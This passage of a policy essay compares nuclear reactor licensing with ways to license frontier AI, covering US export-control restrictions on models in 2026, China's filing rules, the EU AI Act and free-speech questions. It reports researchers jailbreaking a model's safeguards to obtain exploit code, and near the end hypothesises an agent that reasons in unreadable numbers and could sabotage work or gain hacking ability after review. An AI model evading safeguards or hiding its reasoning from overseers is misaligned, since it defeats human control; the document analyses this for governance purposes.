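Supporters of the order think the NRC spent decades counting the risks of building reactors while ignoring the risks of not building them, such as deaths from coal pollution. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, also said at an energy conference in June 2026 that soaring demand for electricity required regulators to act faster, and that independence "does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026).

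Much of that demand comes from AI data centres, which worries Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI companies want electricity sooner than anyone can safely build reactors, and that governments are lowering safety standards to close the gap. The order told the NRC to reconsider two long-standing principles: that any dose of radiation may do some harm, and that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf object that nobody has produced a tested replacement for either. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the firms that will supply their power, because an investor in a hurry may put pressure on an operator's safety culture.

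The NRC's July 2026 proposal would still assume that any radiation dose may do harm, but would replace the open-ended duty to reduce doses with a graded approach.

Guerra and Khlaaf also oppose using language models to draft licensing documents. Engineers write a safety argument partly to find out whether it is sound, and a company that generates the text may never notice the gaps. Guerra and Khlaaf call the promised benefits impossible, which seems too strong. A model could reasonably format a document or check it for contradictions, as long as the engineers had done the reasoning themselves and could defend it without the model.

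The argument about independence centres on the safety advisers who raised the boron problem. A rule announced in November 2026 focuses their reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The committee's chairman supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Patteson's *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress had objected in July to a bill that would limit independent reviews.

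The first NuScale design would presumably still have received a full review as the first of its kind. The danger is with designs that look familiar. Boron in cooling water is old technology, and it became a problem only in a new arrangement of vessel and pipes. Whoever decides which designs count as novel has to notice that a new arrangement could cause such a problem before experts have reviewed the design.

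In *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*, Lyman (2026) calls the NRC's construction permit for Long Mott "reckless" and accuses the agency of following the administration's "marching orders" on speed. Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing and support a narrower role for the advisers, but they worry about overcorrection. They point out that a start-up close to bankruptcy has good reason to take risks with its demonstration plant, so the regulator has to be more alert than it was with large, cautious utilities. They also warn that an understaffed agency can meet a deadline on paper by delaying the date from which the time is counted.

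The NRC already had staffing problems before the order. *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the NRC could not tell whether its recruitment incentives worked.

None of the commercial reactors licensed on the new timetable has operated yet, so nobody can say whether faster reviews have missed anything. The NuScale case suggests that the old delay was partly waste and partly time spent finding real faults. A deadline reduces the time spent finding faults along with the waste, unless applicants submit finished designs and the agency has enough experts to review them.

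### What people use the nuclear comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the attention has gone to weapons and diplomacy, specifically early attempts to control the atomic bomb, rivalry between great powers, and international bodies such as the IAEA. Domestic safety regulation is a fourth, relatively new category.

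Writers in that category mostly want a strong outside regulator with deep technical expertise, risk limits set in advance, and systems for reporting accidents. Some would have private auditors check a developer's management and security while a public body tests the most dangerous capabilities. One writer looks at nuclear liability law, which typically makes the plant's operator responsible, limits how much the operator must pay, and requires insurance.

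Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can supply a vocabulary, show what to avoid, or make an ambitious proposal seem thinkable. This is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weaker reason to copy a licensing system, because copying requires the two technologies to be alike in the ways that make licensing work. Hatz found the domestic safety literature quite optimistic about adapting nuclear methods. Some of that optimism may come from how Hatz chose the works. The review left out those that didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations, and someone who thought the comparison useless would have had little reason to write a paper that met those criteria.

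### The case for licensing AI

The best-known proposal is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at leading AI companies. They argue that ordinary regulation might fail because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to make a released model reliably safe, and capable models can spread quickly. Waiting until after release to act may therefore be too late.

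They propose safety standards, a duity to register with the government and report to it, and a way to enforce the standards. Their strongest option for enforcement is to require a government licence to release a frontier model, or even to train one. They would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, and they admit that it could slow innovation and favour established companies.

Khlaaf, who later criticised the 2025 order with Guerra, made the nuclear comparison in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), an article for *Time*. AI executives had been comparing the dangers of their technology to those of nuclear weapons. Khlaaf replied that companies that believe this should accept the same burden of proof as nuclear operators, and that the safety tests they had offered fell far short of it. This argument is effective against executives who warn of extinction and then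 ask for light regulation, but less so against people who never thought AI was that dangerous.

Later proposals often ask for less than a full licence. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from releasing an advanced AI system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The government would learn what the system could do before its release, but the company wouldn't have to persuade anyone that the system was safe.

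### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued the opposing case in a 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They think licensing isn't feasible because the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling. A government might be able to watch five companies with enormous data centres, but in a few years it would have to watch thousands of organisations, and an attacker would need only one unlicensed model.

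Their second argument is that licensing could make society less safe. If only a few companies can get a licence, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and one flaw will affect them all. If the market had many different models, they would fail in more varied ways. That benefit is real but probably limited, because attacks that work on one language model often work on similar ones.

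Open-weight models, which anyone can download, strengthen the argument about feasibility. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in December that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. If an AI regulator took the 18 months that the order allows for a reactor, an open-weight model would match the applicant's about 15 months before the decision. An American licensing requirement also wouldn't bind Kimi's Chinese developer.

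Supporters of licensing can reply that Raschka's estimate comes from general benchmark scores, so the gap in a particular dangerous ability could be wider or narrower. They can also argue that if open-weight developers learn partly from the published answers of closed models, holding back a closed model would also slow its imitators. Finally, three months is typical for models of a familiar kind, but nobody knows how long competitors would take to copy a new architecture, particularly one whose developer kept the method secret. These are reasons to keep any review short and to reserve it for systems that are hard to copy, but they don't solve the problem of a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

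Opponents also fear that licensing would protect the largest companies. Some critics became suspicious when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Suppose a licence costs $50 million in tests and fees. A start-up that spends $100 million a year would need half its budget to get one, while a company that spends $10 billion would need half a per cent. Congress faced the same difficulty with reactors and cut the NRC's hourly rate for developers of advanced designs to less than half the usual rate. A government could do that for AI too, or pay for the tests itself, though neither would compensate a small company for the months it spent waiting.

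### Liability, disclosure and resilience

Some opponents of licensing would rely on the courts instead. The usual objection is that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter a catastrophe that no company could pay for. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests making companies pay extra after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If an accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, for example, a court might add $10 million to the award. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and a judge can estimate the odds. In an economic model by Guerreiro and colleagues, liability also does little to deter a developer that believes its system is harmless.

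Disclosure rules are cheaper than licensing and interfere less, and they help governments understand AI systems before deciding on anything stricter. But disclosure doesn't delay a release, so it helps mainly with harms that can be corrected later.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society harder to damage no matter who built the AI. For example, companies can patch their software faster, and laboratories that make synthetic DNA can check what their customers order. Unlike a licence, these measures work against foreign, stolen and open-weight models. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biology study expected DNA screening, together with stronger safeguards on models, to remove most of the added risk of an epidemic. They didn't estimate the effect of screening alone.

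Defenders still have to know what to defend against. The developer of a new architecture may be the only one who can tell them, and a review before release would give them time to prepare. Licensing and resilience are therefore less opposed for new architectures than the debate suggests. Nuclear power has long combined several of these approaches. Reactor owners need a licence, carry liability insurance, report mishaps and prepare emergency plans.

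### A drug regulator for AI, or a regulator of companies

Many proposals are modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rather than the NRC. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined the idea with Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on experiments the applicant must carry out first, and find four ways frontier AI fits it badly.

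An AI model is hard to define as a product because, unlike a pill with its fixed formula, it changes with each update and each tool that a customer connects. Its harms are also harder to anticipate. A drug trial can count heart attacks because doctors know to look for them, but nobody has a full list of what a new model might do wrong. Harm from an AI system can also spread to people who never used it, whereas a drug's side effects mostly stay with the patient. Finally, several companies may share the work of training, adapting and selling one model, so it isn't obvious who should apply for the licence.

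Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit AI poorly, but they don't rule approval out. They expect governments to learn from milder regulation and better tests, and perhaps to adopt approval later. This seems sensible if harms grow gradually. It is riskier if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, because governments might learn from that failure.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer, which avoids the problem of defining the product. Their rules would apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year, whatever models they make. Small companies would be exempt. A regulator would examine how a company handles security, internal use and risky experiments, much of which happens before there is a finished model to test. The approach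 would work equally well with disclosure duties or licences.

Regulating companies also solves part of the problem of novelty. A rule about a developer's conduct still applies if the developer changes its architecture or lets its models keep learning, while a rule about training compute may not. But a spending threshold would miss a small laboratory that discovers a much cheaper way to train a dangerous system. And good management doesn't show that a particular system is safe. NuScale's risk assessment left out the boron even though the company was well funded and had capable engineers.

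## How governments have controlled AI releases so far

Governments have begun to control who may use particular AI models, mostly without deciding whether to regulate the model or its developer. The United States did so repeatedly in 2026, although its administration says it opposes licensing. China has required approval for public chatbots since 2023. The European Union and several American states mainly require companies to assess and disclose risks.

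### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told several agencies to design a voluntary review of models that are unusually good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

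The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance before release. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't use it to sue an agency that wanted more time.

The 30-day limit was a compromise. A draft from May had allowed 90 days and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A month is enough time for only some tests. Britain's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra through its hardest simulated network in four days, but Active Site's laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks. The limit may work while the review covers only hacking. If the government added biology, it would have to start its trials earlier or accept weaker evidence.

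The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other ways the review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, or the government could define the covered models too narrowly. The order also left unclear what resources the agencies would have to develop the tests.

### Three days on the market

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who would use it to defend computer systems. At 5.21 pm on 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, could use either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice,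 so it switched both versions off for everyone.

This was a licence requirement in the ordinary sense, because access without the department's permission was unlawful. It formally applied only to foreigners, and it came after the release.

The letter relied on two export-control powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product is too likely to reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this use of the powers novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies since 2009 that letting a customer use software remotely isn't an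 export. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreigner in the world.

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The officials' alarm was understandable because Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards. Anyone who got past all of them would have a hacking tool that Anthropic gave only to trusted partners.

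Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that probably no developer today can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, or methods of bypassing safeguards. Before the launch, outside testers and the company's own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. It had therefore tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and kept customer data for 30 days to trace the ones that worked. The company argued that nobody could release a new model if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

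That is a good argument about the standard, because if a licence requires that no bypass exists, every current model fails and the test can't separate the safer models from the more dangerous ones. But the remaining risk could still have been unacceptable, even though perfect safeguards are impossible.

Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop them. But nearly all the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. The company says the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that officials described the jailbreak only verbally.

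### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 institutions use Mythos 5 again. His letter, which Fortune (2026) quotes, said Anthropic's work with the government had made "significant progress" on the risks. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if a regulator cares mainly about who is using a model, because a power company's security team with a dangerous tool is probably less of a worry than millions of strangers with a safer one.

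Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It succeeds in more than 99 per cent of cases. If the figure were exactly 99 per cent and each attempt were independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice a user who kept trying. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

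The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick wrote that he was lifting them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, had by then tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that good, the case for withdrawing the model looks weak in hindsight. The government had also helped to test them before the launch, so it could have raised its doubts then.

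The government imposed the restrictions in an afternoon and took 18 days to remove them. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and outsiders couldn't check the decision against a standard because the department hadn't published one.

A customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Such cases are hard to win because export-control law exempts the department's decisions from the statute that normally governs court review of government agencies. Challengers instead have to show that the department went beyond its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

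Anthropic didn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It asked for that power to come from a statute, with a transparent process based on technical facts.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, citing security, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

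OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), it called the preview a short-term step taken at the government's request, and said it didn't want this kind of release to become a long-term arrangement. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and the public launch followed on 9 July.

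A White House official disputed that account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. That is legally correct, since no statute or order prevented OpenAI from launching on 26 June. But two weeks earlier the government had forced a rival's best models off the market within hours, and OpenAI had good reason to expect similar treatment if it refused.

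*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes how the practice spread in July. Two people familiar with the matter said the government had begun to decide which companies could get early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The White House again denied that it approves releases.

### A framework the public can't read

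The June order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House went through the framework with staff from large technology companies.

Three people familiar with the policy said it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption spares small developers and avoids a rule that the government couldn't enforce on Chinese laboratories. But it leaves out the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a hacking ability that triggered a review of a closed model in spring could appear in a free, downloadable model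 by autumn.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their complaint that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, because the government had shown the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A start-up can't prepare for a test if only its larger competitors know what it involves.

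The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, by the AI critic Marcus (2026), the group received 132 pages, which revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

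Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He was writing in mid-October, before the framework was published, and could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The label fits how developers have had to behave, but a true licensing system would also bind the regulator. An applicant for a reactor licence knows which rules it must meet and can challenge a refusal, while developers under the American framework carry much of the burden of a licence without those protections.

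The government has reasonable grounds for keeping some of this secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, and foreign hackers would learn what worries the government most. Nuclear regulators handle a similar problem by publishing the outline of the design basis threat and keeping its details secret. The US government could likewise publish who decides, how long they have, and what happens to a model that reaches the threshold, without revealing any test questions.

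### The September accord

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord contains no dates.

In early December, AI companies agreed to safety measures with deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing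 their work.

The accord is closer to regulating companies than to licensing models, since none of these commitments makes a release depend on the auditor's findings. The companies also choose and pay their auditors and write the standards. If the auditors can report to the government as well as to the company, audits could still produce useful evidence for a later licensing system, particularly about internal use, which the June order doesn't cover.

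### China's filing system

Of the large AI powers, China comes closest to licensing general-purpose AI. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, officials question the company and test its service, and the service can't launch until they accept the filing. They had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

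China has also published numerical pass marks, which is rare for language models. A technical document from 2024 lists 31 risks and requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering them. Assessors sample at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of legitimate ones. The last rule stops a company from passing by making its model refuse nearly everything. American officials set no public limit on refusals of legitimate requests for Fable 5, whose new classifier blocked more harmless requests.

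Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot says, including political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A sample of 1,000 answers is suitable for finding common failures of that kind but poorly suited to finding rare and catastrophic ones, because even if all 1,000 answers were acceptable, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000.

The rules set no fixed deadline for the regulator, and the process often takes months. They don't create a special appeal process, so a company would have to use China's general procedures for challenging official decisions. They also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything under these rules.

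### The European Union and three American states

The EU's AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the Act's compute threshold. It must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the Code of Practice send the Commission a report on the model's risks around the time of release, but they don't have to wait for a reply.

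The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU courts can review the Commission's decisions. So the EU could do roughly what the US government did to Fable 5, but under a published law. The EU process would probably take much longer, and the delay would matter if the model were dangerous and already in use.

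California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. This gives the framework some legal force, though a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

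New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have gone further by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have needed a licence. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the state could have sued them later. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments, due to take effect in January 2027, that replaced most of the bill with duties like California's. Illinois followed with a similar law that adds outside audits. All three states require developers to disclose information but not to get approval before releasing a model.

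| Regime | Who decides | Approval before release? | Time taken | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce Secretary | Yes, for foreign users | Immediate effect, lifted after 18 days | Lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| US voluntary review | NSA director decides which models it covers | Not formally | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None in the order |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Yes, for public services | Often months | General administrative law |
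| EU AI Act | Developer first, then the Commission | No, but the Commission can order withdrawal | No waiting period | EU courts |
| California, New York, Illinois | Developer | No | No waiting period | Courts, if the state seeks a penalty |

### Bills in Congress

A federal statute could replace the American mix of letters and requests. Of the current proposals, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to requiring approval before release, because it would make government testing compulsory.

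The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations before certain AI systems come into use. It deals mainly with discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, so it would do little about a model that is good at hacking. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules on transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models.

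Any bill that hasn't become law lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Prior restraint

An American licensing law would also face a constitutional challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

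In one of the few cases that went the other way, a federal judge in 1979 ordered a magazine, *The Progressive*, not to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case some months later, after other publications had printed similar information. A court may therefore accept prior restraint when the possible harm is extreme, but an order against one publisher doesn't help much once others have the same knowledge.

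Whether releasing an AI model counts as speech is unsettled. The nearest precedents concern encryption software, which the US government once treated as a weapon under its export rules. In 1999, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the decision isn't binding. Another appeal court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech. A third agreed in 2001 but allowed the government to regulate what code does when it runs.

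A developer that publishes weights can compare itself to Bernstein, because it is giving information to the public. But weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read them and learn what they express. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers has a weaker claim, because the government would be regulating a service. It can still argue that the model's answers are speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot and a teenager's death, and higher courts haven't settled the question.

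The constitutional objection to licensing is strongest for published weights, but that is also where review before release matters most, because the developer can't take them back.

A licensing law might survive a court challenge if its procedures are careful. In 1965 the Supreme Court considered a Maryland law that required a censor's approval before a cinema could show a film. It held that under such a law the censor must decide within a short fixed time and bear the burden of going to court, and a judge must rule promptly. If courts applied the same test to AI, a statute with written criteria and a 30-day deadline would have a much better chance than the letter of 12 June, which Anthropic says didn't explain the specific concern.

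Calling a scheme voluntary doesn't necessarily protect it from legal challenge either. In 1963 the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island commission's practice of sending book distributors lists of objectionable titles. The distributors were formally free to ignore the lists, but a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done. In 2024 the court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. If releasing a model counts as speech, a developer in OpenAI's position could argue that the request to limit GPT-5.6 was coercive, but it would have to be willing to sue a government whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

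### How a new architecture would fare

The office agent in the earlier example keeps learning from its work and reasons in strings of numbers that nobody can read. Its developer might have found a learning method that needs less computation and trained the agent with 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is below the compute thresholds in both California and the EU, so neither law would cover the agent automatically. The European Commission could still designate the agent as a systemic risk if the Commission learned that it existed.

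China's rules apply regardless of training compute. But the agent might not count as a public service if the developer sold it only to companies for internal work. If it did count, the regulator would test its answers for forbidden content, which would reveal little about whether the agent sabotaged its work. The 2024 document tells providers to repeat their own assessment after important updates, but an agent that changes slightly every night might never have an update considered important.

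The American review tests hacking ability instead of design, which suits a new architecture. But it would measure the agent only at the time of the test, and an agent that learned to break into networks during six months of work in a company's IT department could cross the threshold long after the review ended. The review also depends on developers volunteering and on testers knowing how to draw out the abilities of an unfamiliar system.

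The EU has the most suitable powers for judging such an agent once it has been designated. The Act covers risks such as loss of human control whatever the agent's design, and the Commission can test the agent and order its withdrawal. But the EU lacks a trigger based on novelty and an acceptance standard that the developer didn't write. Under the US reactor rules, a significant difference from earlier designs is itself a reason to demand more evidence. A developer subject to the AI regimes could completely change how its model learns without any authority asking whether the old tests still worked.
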